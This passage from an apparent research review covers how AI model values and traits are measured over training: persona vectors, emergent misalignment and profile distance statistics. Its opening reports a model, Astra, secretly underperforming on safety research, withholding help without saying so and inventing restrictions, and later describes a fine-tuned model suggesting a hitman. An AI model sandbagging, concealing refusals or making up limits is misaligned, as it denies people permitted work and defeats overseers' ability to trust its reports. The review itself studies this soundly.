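The gap also grew from close to zero to six percentage points during Astra's reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. This is good evidence that training changed how Astra handles the two kinds of work, but growing skill may explain part of the increase. A checkpoint that completed 2.5% of the safety items and 4% of the capabilities items would fall short by the same proportion as the finished model, yet its gap would be only 1.5 points. Comparing the ratios as well as the gaps at each checkpoint would help.

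OpenAI investigated whether Astra had come to care less about safety by looking for an explanation in the model's written reasoning and recalculating the gap after leaving out more and more of the attempts.

| Attempts included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without those where the reasoning showed an intention to withhold help secretly | 4.7 |
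| Also without those where the reasoning expressed any ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 |

So the shortfall seems to be linked to ethical doubts. Instructions to be careful increased the gap by 50%, which also suggests caution. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in Astra's reasoning. The table doesn't prove that the doubts caused the shortfall, because leaving out attempts with ethical doubts also leaves out the most questionable tasks, and Astra may have done badly on those for other reasons.

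Safety researchers often have to do things that would be harmful elsewhere, such as training a model to evade its monitors. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes several people who think this is why Astra underperformed. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, suspects that safety research resembles the requests that models learn to refuse, but not closely enough for them to refuse it outright. If so, Astra may value avoiding harm just as much as Sol did but misjudge which tasks are harmful, which would be a change in belief rather than in values.

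This doesn't explain why Astra kept quiet about it. Neel Nanda, another researcher whom thezvi quotes, points out that an aligned model would tell the user that it didn't want to help. If one of Astra's priorities changed, it was more likely openness than safety. IT之家 reports that, in certain tests, one of the automated graders used in reinforcement learning rated secretly reduced help above open refusal and full help. OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader was responsible. OpenAI also found a fine-tuning dataset that made Astra more likely to invent restrictions on what it was allowed to do. Subtracting that dataset's effect on the parameters removed the gap, but the dataset alone didn't seem enough to explain it.

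### Finding a trait in a model's activations

While a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which can be several thousand numbers long. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the point tends to move in a particular direction when the model displays a trait, they can use that direction to measure the trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues did this in *Persona Vectors* (2025) for traits such as evil and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right.

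Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, applied a similar method to seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that expressed it and five that contradicted it. For harmlessness, for example, one instruction told the model to be safe and responsible, and another told it that it had no safety constraints. They combined each instruction with the same 30 questions and recorded the activations just before the model began to answer. This gave them 150 lists of activations on each side. The trait direction, d, is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

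d = (average with the trait − average against it) ÷ length of that difference

At each later checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and averaged the activations. The shift along the trait direction at checkpoint k is:

shift = h(k) · d − h(0) · d

Here h(k) is the average at checkpoint k, h(0) is the average before fine-tuning, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products.

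Suppose a model had only two activations. They average (4, 5) under the instructions to be harmless and (1, 1) under the opposite ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Before fine-tuning, the activations on neutral prompts average (2, 1), which gives a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If they average (1, 0) after fine-tuning, the score is 0.6, a shift of 1.4 away from harmlessness. If they average (6, −2) instead, the score is still 2.0, even though the activations have moved much further, because none of that movement is along this direction.

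A direction could just reflect the wording of the instructions, so researchers test whether it affects behaviour. They add it to the activations while the model is writing, which they call *steering*, and see whether the model displays more of the trait.

The directions can change during long training runs. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, 2026) looked for directions for four traits in checkpoints of OLMo 3. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and even these early ones could steer the finished model. But the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the direction at the end of pre-training, so a shift of 1 along the final direction would register as only 0.3 along the early one. Researchers could find the direction afresh at each checkpoint, but then they would be measuring each checkpoint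 along a different direction. Surveys have a similar problem when words change their meaning from one survey to the next. These changes in direction should matter less during a short fine-tuning run, for which Nghiem and colleagues keep their directions fixed.

### A requested value can look like a held one

A model can express a value because it was instructed to, or without being asked. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared the two for Schwartz's ten values. They collected 26,334 real questions to chatbots and had models answer them with and without an instruction such as "You value Stimulation". Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The researchers then took the average activations of the answers that expressed the value and subtracted the average of those that didn't. They did this separately for the answers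 given with the instruction, which produced a "prompted" direction, and for those given without it, which produced an "intrinsic" direction.

The intrinsic and prompted directions for a value partly overlap, and the shared part seems to carry the value's meaning. When Han and colleagues plotted the shared part for each value, related values lay near each other, roughly as in Schwartz's circle. Steering a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model along the intrinsic directions raised its scores on Schwartz's questionnaire by an average of 1.74 points on a six-point scale, and steering it along the prompted directions raised them by an average of 2.21 points.

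The researchers then removed what each pair of intrinsic and prompted directions had in common. What was left of the intrinsic directions raised the scores by only 0.47 points, while what was left of the prompted directions still raised them by 1.62. The part left in the prompted directions was similar for all ten values, so it is unlikely to be specific to any one of them.

This common component turned out to be largely about following instructions. When Han and colleagues steered a Llama model along it and gave the model harmful requests with instructions to comply, the share of successful attacks on one set of requests rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. Steering also helped models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translations, which have little to do with values.

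A checkpoint could therefore move along a prompted "benevolence" direction because training had made the model more obedient. Nghiem and colleagues' method should be less vulnerable to this because it gives the model an instruction on both sides of the comparison, which should cancel out some of the effect of obedience. Some may remain, since a safety-trained model probably follows an instruction to be responsible more readily than one to ignore all constraints.

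### Does narrow training change a persona gradually or abruptly?

Training on one narrow task can affect many traits at once. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of ordinary questions, compared with 0% before. For example, when a user said she was fed up with her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. It didn't appear when users in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, so it seems to depend more on the intentions the examples imply than on the code itself.

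One explanation is that the model has already learned a malicious character from human writing, and the training brings it out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions that was common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training data and was present before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. Together, both results are strong evidence that the directions help cause the behaviour.

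*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) broke the activations of four models into separate features and found that fine-tuning shifted only 7–27% of them. Features related to sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those for refusal and empathy became less active. Alternatively, training may damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart, rather than move it from one character to another. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by training a model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires in other roles.

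The evidence on speed is mixed. Betley and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model every 10 training steps. Models trained on insecure code and those trained on secure code changed in similar ways at first, then diverged after about 40 steps. From then on, the model trained on insecure code became steadily more likely to choose misaligned answers.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found a much sharper change in DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. The model showed no significant misalignment up to step 8, when it had learned 93% of the coding task in one run and all of it in the other. In the run where it had learned 93%, its alignment then deteriorated sharply. Only 2 of the 12 open models in the study became misaligned in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

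Researchers disagree about whether developers can prevent misalignment by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein found that this worked in five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, with at least 90% of the task learned. Betley and colleagues doubt it would help, because their model kept getting better at the task after misalignment appeared. Whether it works may depend on the model and on how much of the task a developer is willing to give up.

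Some of the apparent suddenness may come from the test. Schreiber and Goldstein count a checkpoint as safe if its 720 answers are not significantly worse than those of a model trained on secure code. A small early decline might not be statistically significant, so a gradual change could seem to begin late. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) didn't use such a cut-off and found that misalignment usually rose smoothly, on a logarithmic curve, as models got better at predicting their training data. In some runs, though, most of that learning happened very quickly.

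The training method also affects how quickly activations shift. Nghiem and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. With LoRA, the activations shifted over roughly 60 steps. When they trained all the parameters of the same models, the shift levelled off within 10 steps. The shift went in nearly the same direction in both cases, but someone who measured only every 10 steps would call the first gradual and the second abrupt.

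### Where the methods disagree

Forced choices can contradict what a model says about itself. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing people from one country above people from another when asked directly, even though its choices imply that it does. The denial may be a polite habit from training, but the choices could also be an artefact of the prompt. Giving the model matched applications that differ only in nationality would be a better test of how it would allocate medical aid, for example.

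Matched tasks also revealed much more than OpenAI could see by reading Astra's reasoning. In employees' everyday use, the reasoning showed a decision to secretly withhold help in only 0.25% of safety requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. But in the coding test, Astra completed nearly 40% fewer items when the work was about safety. A matched task measures only one difference at a time, so researchers need to suspect a problem before they can test for it.

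Activations can reveal a change even if nobody thinks of the right question to ask, but they also shift when nothing has gone wrong. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and on harmless answers to the same questions. The harmless answers moved the Llama model 72% as far along the seven trait directions as the dangerous ones did, yet fewer than 0.5% of its later answers were misaligned. The total distance therefore predicted behaviour poorly, but the pattern across the seven traits predicted it much better. A program trained to recognise the patterns that go with misalignment missed only 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints in the main test, which used other datasets, but it failed on models that were already misaligned when training began.

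The program also gave little advance warning. Across 24 runs that ended in misalignment, it raised the alarm before the answers crossed the danger threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four.

In OLMo 3, activations and answers even seem to show opposite changes in sycophancy. Blank and colleagues found that the model gave in to users more often after DPO, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that sycophancy decreases at this stage. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues measure how much steering increases the trait, by subtracting the unsteered score from the steered score. If the steered score is 90 out of 100 both before and after DPO, while the unsteered score rises from 12 to 32, the effect of steering falls from 78 to 58 even though the model has become more sycophantic.

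## Calculating the distance between two value profiles

Researchers can build value profiles from questionnaires, choices or model answers. There are several formulas for calculating the distance between two profiles, and the formula they use can affect which of two changes looks larger.

Suppose Farid and Greta both rate benevolence at 5, security at 4, achievement at 3 and hedonism at 2. Ten years later, Farid's ratings are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and Greta's are 4, 5, 3 and 2.

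| Measure | Farid | Greta | Who changed more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 1 | 0.5 | Farid |
| Euclidean distance | 2 | 1.41 | Farid |
| Euclidean distance between centred scores | 0 | 1.41 | Greta |
| Rank correlation with the first profile | 1 | 0.8 | Greta |

Farid changed more by the first two measures, but his priorities are the same as before, with the same gaps between them. Greta changed more by the other two, because she now puts security above benevolence.

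### Adding up the differences

The simplest measure is the average number of points by which the ratings moved. If x and y are the first and second ratings of each value, and k is the number of values:

mean absolute difference = Σ|x − y| ÷ k

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, used this measure on the Schwartz profiles of more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Cultures differed by 0.354 on average, and demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306. Such figures help in judging whether a change is large. A person whose profile moved by 0.3 on the same scale would have changed about as much as one age group or region typically differs from another.

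The mean absolute difference can't distinguish one large change from several small ones. If Farid had only raised hedonism from 2 to 6, the result would still be 1. The Euclidean distance gives large changes more weight by squaring them:

Euclidean distance = √Σ(x − y)²

The Euclidean distance between two profiles is 4 if only hedonism changes, by four points, and 2 if four values change by one point each. It also grows with the number of values measured. A one-point change in every value gives a distance of 2 with four values, 3.16 with ten and 4.36 with nineteen, so researchers should divide each distance by √k, where k is the number of values, before comparing results from different questionnaires.

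Both measures register a general rise or fall in the ratings, unless the researcher centres the scores first.

### Comparing the shape of two profiles

A correlation ignores the general level of the ratings and compares their pattern. With x̄ and ȳ as the averages of the two profiles, the Pearson correlation is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The Spearman or rank correlation uses only the order of the values. If d is the number of places by which a value has moved, and there are no ties:

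ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (k(k² − 1))

Two of Greta's values moved by one place each, so ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. (Her Pearson correlation happens to be 0.8 too.)

*Clinical subtyping using community detection* shows that who counts as similar can depend on whether similarity is measured by distance or correlation. In its example, Ali scores 95 for verbal ability, Bobby 90 and Charu 140, so Ali is closer to Bobby by distance. But if Ali and Charu are both strongest in verbal ability and Bobby is strongest in motor tasks, Ali's profile correlates better with Charu's.

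A correlation can miss a large change because it ignores the size of the gaps between ratings. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* points out that the Pearson correlation treats two profiles as identical if a straight line relates them. If Farid's ratings changed from 5, 4, 3 and 2 to 3.3, 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0, he would hardly have any priorities left, but the correlation would still be 1.

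A correlation can also exaggerate a small change. If those four ratings then became 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, the correlation would be −1, a complete reversal, though no rating had moved by more than 0.3. *Whose Values?* (2025), which scores social media posts for 19 values, reports a similar problem. Many of the scores are zero, so a small change in one value's score can move it past many others in the ranking. The study therefore reports the average error in points alongside the rank correlation.

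These disagreements also occur in real data. Psychologists who study careers have several indices of how well a person's interests fit a job or field of study. According to *The Interest Profiles and Interest Congruence of Male and Female Students*, correlations between these indices have ranged from 0.05 to 0.98, and the choice of index has changed the results on job satisfaction.

### Allowing for values that go together

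Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tend to rise and fall together, so a rise in both power and achievement is partly the same change counted twice. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Researchers first divide each difference by the standard deviation of that value among people, and then use the correlations between values. For two values with differences d₁ and d₂ and a correlation of r:

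D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r × d₁ × d₂) ÷ (1 − r²)

Suppose power and achievement have a correlation of 0.6. If both rise by half a standard deviation, D is 0.56. If power rises and achievement falls by that amount, D is 1.12, twice as large, because people who score high on one value tend to score high on the other. The Euclidean distance between the standardized scores would be 0.71 in both cases. For any number of values, *Watch-wearing as a marker of conscientiousness* gives the formula as D = √(d′S⁻¹d), where d is the list of standardized differences and S is the table of correlations.

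This measure is known mainly from a dispute about personality differences between men and women. *The Distance Between Mars and Venus* argues that averaging the differences on single traits greatly underestimates the overall difference, because many small differences can add up. According to *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge*, men's and women's scores overlap by more than 85% on most single traits, but D across 15 traits together was 1.49, which suggests an overlap of 30% or less. Both results can be right, because the average measures how much two groups differ on a typical trait, while D reflects how well we could guess someone's group from the whole profile.

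A large D is therefore easy to misread. *Statistical indices of masculinity-femininity* warns that with 15 traits, even people with typical profiles are unlikely to be close to their group's average. A person one standard deviation from the average on each of 15 uncorrelated traits would be √15, or about 3.9, from the average profile. D can also vary a lot between samples. The watch-wearing study found a D of 0.69 between the personalities of people who do and don't wear watches, but only 0.23 when it repeated the comparison.

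Using D on values has two further problems. First, centred scores always add up to zero, so their correlation table has no inverse, and researchers have to drop a value or use a substitute for the inverse. Second, measuring a model's change with correlations from human surveys assumes that the model's values are related to each other in the same way as people's. Ye and colleagues' five factors fitted models' answers better than Schwartz's values did, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

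### Comparing sets of answers

A country gives thousands of answers to a survey question, and a researcher can also ask a model the same question many times. Since an average can hide a split into two camps, researchers often compare the shares of people who gave each answer. If p and q are the earlier and later shares, the simplest measure is the total variation distance:

total variation = ½ Σ|p − q|

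It is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one set into the other. Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the shares as ratios:

KL(p, q) = Σ p × log(p ÷ q)

The result depends on which set comes first, and it is infinite if q contains no example of an answer that occurs in p. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each set with m, the average of the two:

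JS = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms, ranges from 0 for identical sets of answers to 1 for sets with no answer in common. Some papers, including *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), report its square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, so a result of 0.31 in one paper can appear as 0.56 in another.

None of these measures uses the order of the answers. Suppose everyone in a town rates the importance of tradition at 3 on a five-point scale, and later half of them rate it at 4. The total variation is 0.5 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.31. If that half had moved to 5 instead, both figures would be the same, even though those people had moved twice as far.

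The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. If we picture the answers as piles of earth, it is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved multiplied by how far it moves. Half the town moving one point gives 0.5, and half moving two points gives 1. On a scale with steps of one point, the formula is:

W₁ = Σ|F(p) − F(q)|

Here F is the share of answers at or below each point on the scale. *ChronoCulture* (2026) divides the result by the length of the scale, so that questions with different scales can be compared. The town's two results become 0.125 and 0.25.

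*Reward Model Perspectives* uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and the Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered ones, which seems sensible. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the two distances, but different kinds of change can then produce the same average. To use the Wasserstein distance, researchers also need to know how far apart the answers are. People may see a bigger difference between "not important" and "rather important" than between "rather important" and "very important", but a scale numbered 1, 2 and 3 treats the two differences as equal.

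The measured distance depends on how finely researchers divide the answers. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared the labels that two groups of people gave to speeches and found a total variation of 0.45 with fine-grained labels and 0.19 with broad ones. Distances are also less reliable for small groups. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the answers of 15 people are less stable than those of 350, and random differences alone will push any distance above zero.

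These measures also can't detect changes that cancel out. When Ana and Chloe swapped their ratings of security in the earlier example, the group's set of answers stayed the same, so all the distances were zero.

### The cultural fixation index

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, adapted a measure from genetics to compare countries. Biologists use the fixation index to measure how far two populations differ in their gene variants. Muthukrishna and colleagues treat each survey question as a gene and each answer as a variant:

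cultural fixation index = (H_T − H_G) ÷ H_T

H_T is the chance that two people drawn from the combined populations give different answers, and H_G is the chance that two people from the same population do.

Suppose two countries have equal populations, and two thirds of people in one and one third in the other say that religion is important. Half of the combined population says so, so the chance that two people drawn from it disagree, H_T, is 2 × ½ × ½, or ½. Within either country, that chance is 2 × ⅔ × ⅓, or 4/9. The index is therefore (½ − 4/9) ÷ ½, or 0.11. It would be 0 if the two countries answered alike, and 1 if everyone in one said yes and everyone in the other said no. (The paper's formula for questions with several answers would give 2 in that last case, because it divides by the number of populations minus one.) The researchers average the index over all questions.

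One study calculated the distances between countries' values from the answers that 170,247 people in 80 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 2005 and 2014. Canada was 0.026 from the United States, Japan 0.115, China 0.150 and Egypt 0.234. Regions within India differed by 0.11 on average, about as much as Japan differs from the United States, while regions within the United States differed by only 0.01.

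The index can detect differences that averages miss. Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on a well-known scale of individualism, but Brazilians differ more from one another in their beliefs and values than Turks do. Jackson and Medvedev's measure of divergence uses country averages, so it would miss this difference too. Some evidence also links the index to behaviour. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* cites a study of four herding peoples in Kenya in which groups further apart on the index cooperated less with each other.

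Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, prefer a continuous measure like this to sorting countries into Western and other cultures. One such sorting grouped Chile with Germany and Sweden but not with Uruguay. On the index, Chile (0.078) and Uruguay (0.084) are almost equally far from the United States.

To measure change, a researcher could treat one country at two dates as two populations. But the index isn't proportional to the change, so a steady trend would appear to accelerate. If support for a policy rises from 50% to 60%, 70% and then 80%, the distances from the starting point are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.10.

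The index would also miss some changes. People in some cultures choose extreme answers more readily than people in others, so Muthukrishna and colleagues combined "very important" with "rather important", and "not very important" with "not at all important". A country where everyone moved from "rather important" to "very important" would show no change.

Another method can give a different answer about which countries are closest. *Machine Learning Culture* trains a program to tell which of two countries a person comes from, and takes higher accuracy to mean that the countries are further apart. Its distances from the United States correlate with those on the fixation index at 0.76, and its distances from China at 0.63. But it puts Sweden among the countries closest to China, while on the fixation index Sweden (0.186) is further from China than the United States is (0.150).

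### A shift in the average or a change in spread

Researchers who compare groups on several values at once can use a second version of the Wasserstein distance, which squares the distances that answers move. If the scores follow a bell curve, it separates into two parts. For a single value:

W₂² = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose a country's average rating of security rises from 3.0 to 3.3 and the standard deviation falls from 1.0 to 0.6. The squared distance, W₂², is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so the distance is 0.5. The shift in the average accounts for 36% of the squared distance and the change in spread for 64%, so the main change is that people agree more closely with one another.

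For several values, the formula is:

W₂² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

The first term is the squared Euclidean distance between the two lists of averages, μ₁ and μ₂. In the second, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are tables of how much each value varies and how the values vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting table. The bell-curve assumption matters because the formula would give a distance of zero between a country divided into two hostile camps and one where most people are near the middle, if both had the same average and standard deviation.

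### Are models further from people than countries are from each other?

In the largest comparison of this kind, Zhang and colleagues used W₂ to compare 106 models with about 95,000 people who took part in the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. They converted the answers to 242 survey questions into scores on Schwartz's ten values. Each model answered every question in 625 imagined situations that differed in economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank.

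The two most distant countries were 0.484 apart. Most models were further than that from their nearest country, and about 92% of the squared gap came from the difference in averages. The models also tended to vary less than people, and 11 of 21 representative models had a smaller spread than the least varied country.

Zhang and colleagues also report the Euclidean distance between each model's average profile and that of all the survey respondents. The distance averaged 0.984 for the closed models in their main table and 0.752 for the open ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was furthest away, at 1.505.

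A model looks more unusual when compared with countries than with individuals, because averaging millions of people removes most of their differences. Zhang and colleagues found that two individuals are 0.527 apart on average, more than the two most distant countries. They also sorted the respondents into five types. The rarest type, about a tenth of the sample, scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction, and its average profile was 0.691 from everyone's average. Claude Opus 4.6 was closer to everyone's average, at 0.608. A model can therefore differ from every country and still be like some people, though the average closed model was further from everyone's average than any of the five types.

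### How the scoring affects the result

World Values Survey questions aren't designed to measure Schwartz's values, so Zhang and colleagues used five language models to label each question with the values it reflects, and took a majority vote. All five linked the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity. Benevolence, which covers the people one deals with often, seems a more obvious choice. Stimulation and conformity are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, yet anyone who rates friends as important gets a higher score on both.

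Zhang and colleagues take the unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence, but models trained on similar text can share a mistake. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people who independently chose the main value in a short text agreed only 62.4% of the time. For 95% of the texts, at least one of them agreed with the label that models had chosen. The models' labels are therefore often defensible, but so are other labels that would give different profiles.

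If a model answered all the questions as people in some country do, any mapping would put the two close together, as long as both were scored in the same way. So the finding that models answer differently from people is more secure than the size of the gap or the names of the values behind it. Stimulation ranked highest for 9 of the 12 closed models in Zhang and colleagues' main table, but benevolence, security and self-direction ranked highest for most models in *Value Portrait*. The top values also depend on the choice of questions. In *STONIC* (2026), security ranked highest in two sets of moral dilemmas, while conformity and benevolence ranked highest in a set of everyday ones.

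Zhang and colleagues may also have scored people and models differently. Their formula for people is a plain average of answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Their formula for models adds answers to questions that count for a value and subtracts answers to questions that count against it. If the subtraction changed only the models' scores, some of the gap would come from the arithmetic. A constant difference in scoring would change the averages but not the spread, and nearly all of the reported gap is in the averages.

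They don't describe centring the scores either, so a model that rates nearly everything as important would end up far from people even if its priorities were ordinary, just as Farid ended up far from his earlier self. The human data show signs of this problem. About a quarter of respondents belong to a type that scores low on all ten values, and their average profile is a distance of 0.499 from the average for all respondents. Some of them may care less about everything, but others may just tend to choose low ratings.

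The comparison of spread is harder to interpret, because a country's spread comes from different people, while a model's spread comes from one model in different situations. A small spread means that people in the country agree with each other, or that the model is consistent across situations. To measure the same kind of spread in both, researchers would have to put the same people in many imagined situations.

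Zhang and colleagues measure the effects of training and reasoning differently, by reducing the ten values to a two-dimensional map. Such maps tend to keep similar profiles together but can distort longer distances. GPT-5 is closer to people than GPT-4o is on the map (3.876 against 5.275), but GPT-4o is slightly closer when the distance is calculated from all ten values (0.952 against 0.974). A map can help researchers see clusters, but they should calculate distances from the original scores.

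Researchers could test most of these doubts by scoring both groups with one formula, centring the results and repeating the analysis with psychologists' labels. They could also avoid labels by comparing the answers question by question.

### Direction and moral importance

Distances have no direction. If Greta's twin had moved one point towards benevolence and one point away from security, the twin's distance would be 1.41, the same as Greta's, though they moved in opposite directions. In Muthukrishna and colleagues' results, Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) and from China (0.186 and 0.182), but they are 0.261 apart, further than Egypt is from the United States.

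Researchers can keep the direction of a change by subtracting the first profile from the second and reporting the change in each value. They can then check whether two changes point the same way by calculating the cosine similarity of the two lists of changes, which is −1 for Greta and her twin. Zhang and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions, shifted the values of every model they compared. It moved Qwen models almost directly towards people's average, but moved earlier Llama models in a rather different direction.

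Nor does distance tell us whether a change is important. As Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, point out, Schwartz's theory doesn't treat any value as good or bad in itself. A one-point fall in benevolence therefore counts as much as a one-point rise in hedonism, even if only the first makes someone neglect her family. Anyone who disagrees can give each value a weight, w:

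weighted distance = √Σw(x − y)²

Suppose benevolence falls by 1 point in one model, and hedonism rises by 1.5 points in another. If both values have a weight of 1, the second model has changed more, because its distance is 1.5 and the first model's is 1. If benevolence has a weight of 4 instead, the first model's distance rises to 2 (the square root of 4 × 1²), so it has changed more. No survey can show that 4 is the right weight, because the weight expresses a moral judgement about how bad it is to lose concern for others.

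Equal weights are a choice too, and their effect depends on how the questionnaire divides up the values. If it lists protecting nature, tolerance and equality separately instead of combining them as universalism, a change in all three counts three times. The cultural fixation index has a similar problem because Muthukrishna and colleagues give every question the same weight, so a topic with twenty questions counts for more than one with five.

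Even weights that look purely statistical affect which changes count most. An older index of cultural distance divides each squared difference by how much countries vary on that dimension, and the Mahalanobis distance does something similar with variation among people. A change therefore counts for more on a dimension where people differ little. Such a change is unusual but may not be morally important.

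Poole and Jahanbakhsh instead use weights to make a model's advice reflect the user's priorities. They give each value a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1 according to its relevance to the question. This makes sense because priorities depend on the situation. In Yao and colleagues' study, people put conformity above self-direction in questions of law and justice, but self-direction far above conformity in decisions about their own lives. Their questionnaire profiles predicted which of two values they would put first in a particular situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A large distance between two people's questionnaire profiles may therefore be a poor guide to how differently they would act in a given case.

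Researchers who use weights should also publish the change in each value, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

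## Separating real change from measurement error

Two measurements of the same person or model nearly always differ, even if the values haven't changed. People misread a question or hesitate between a 4 and a 5, and a language model's answers are partly random. These differences show up as change in every measure of magnitude or distance. Researchers can estimate how much of a difference is noise if they know how reliable their test is, or if they have measured more than twice.

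### How noise lowers a correlation

If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.56, so that 44% of the variation in its scores is random error, two surveys taken almost at once will correlate at only about 0.56, though nobody's values have changed. To estimate how stable the underlying values are, researchers correct for this:

underlying correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability at the first date × reliability at the second)

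In the Dutch panel that Leijen and colleagues studied, people's scores correlated at 0.44 over twelve years. If the reliability was 0.56 both times, correcting for measurement error raises the correlation to 0.44 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.79. People would then have kept their places relative to one another much better than the raw correlation suggests.

The result depends heavily on the assumed reliability. A reliability of 0.70 would give an underlying correlation of 0.63, and 0.50 would give 0.88. Consecutive surveys in the panel provide a rough check on the assumed 0.56. They were two years apart on average and correlated at 0.53. If the underlying correlation is multiplied by the same factor, s, every year, then reliability × s² is 0.53 and reliability × s¹² is 0.44. Solving these gives a reliability of about 0.55 and an s of 0.98, so 0.56 is a reasonable assumption if change is that steady.

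### Extreme scores and reliable change

Suppose Hanna's score for security is two standard deviations above average. She probably does care about security, but her score that day was probably also too high. With a reliability of 0.56, our best guess for her next score is 0.56 × 2, or 1.12 standard deviations above average, even if her values stay the same. This is called *regression to the mean*. A researcher who selects the people with the highest security scores and surveys them again will find an apparent decline. One remedy is to select people by one survey and measure change between two later ones.

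Clinical psychologists have a similar problem when they want to know whether a patient has improved. Since 1991 they have used the *reliable change index*, which compares a change with the error in the two scores:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

reliable change index = (second score − first score) ÷ √(first standard error² + second standard error²)

If scores follow a bell curve, noise alone pushes the index above 1.96 or below -1.96 only 5% of the time. With a reliability of 0.56, the standard error is 0.66 standard deviations for a single score and 0.94 for the difference between two scores. Hanna's score would therefore have to move by 1.84 standard deviations before we could call the change reliable. With a reliability of 0.90, a move of 0.88 standard deviations would be enough.

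Average changes are much less noisy than individual ones. Among the 1,599 people in the Dutch study, the error in the average change would be about 0.94 ÷ √1,599, or 0.02 standard deviations. A survey can therefore show that a generation has changed without showing that any particular member has.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the index to language models, with exam questions in place of patients. Two versions of a Llama model answered the same 2,000 questions ten times each. The newer version's average score was only 1.6 percentage points higher, but, as with Ana and Chloe, the average combined changes in opposite directions. By the index, the newer version did better on 11.0% of the questions and worse on 10.3%.

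Many of these changes are probably noise, however. Cacioli used a single average error for all questions. For more than half of them, each version was either always right or always wrong, which made the average error small, so a change from five correct answers out of ten to seven counted as reliable. But if a model has an even chance of answering correctly, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two about half the time. The larger changes are more convincing. Half of the questions Cacioli classed as changed had moved by at least five answers in ten, which chance would produce only about 4% of the time.

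Regression to the mean also appears here. Among questions that the older version answered correctly at most 20% of the time, accuracy rose on 163 and fell on none. Among those it answered correctly at least 80% of the time, accuracy fell on 105 and rose on none.

### Telling slow change from noise

Steady decline is only one way for a correlation to fall. Part of what people value may be permanent while the rest comes and goes. The Meta-analytic Stability and Change model, which Anusic and Schimmack proposed in 2016, allows for this. Bagaïni and colleagues used it to analyse repeated measurements of people's willingness to take risks:

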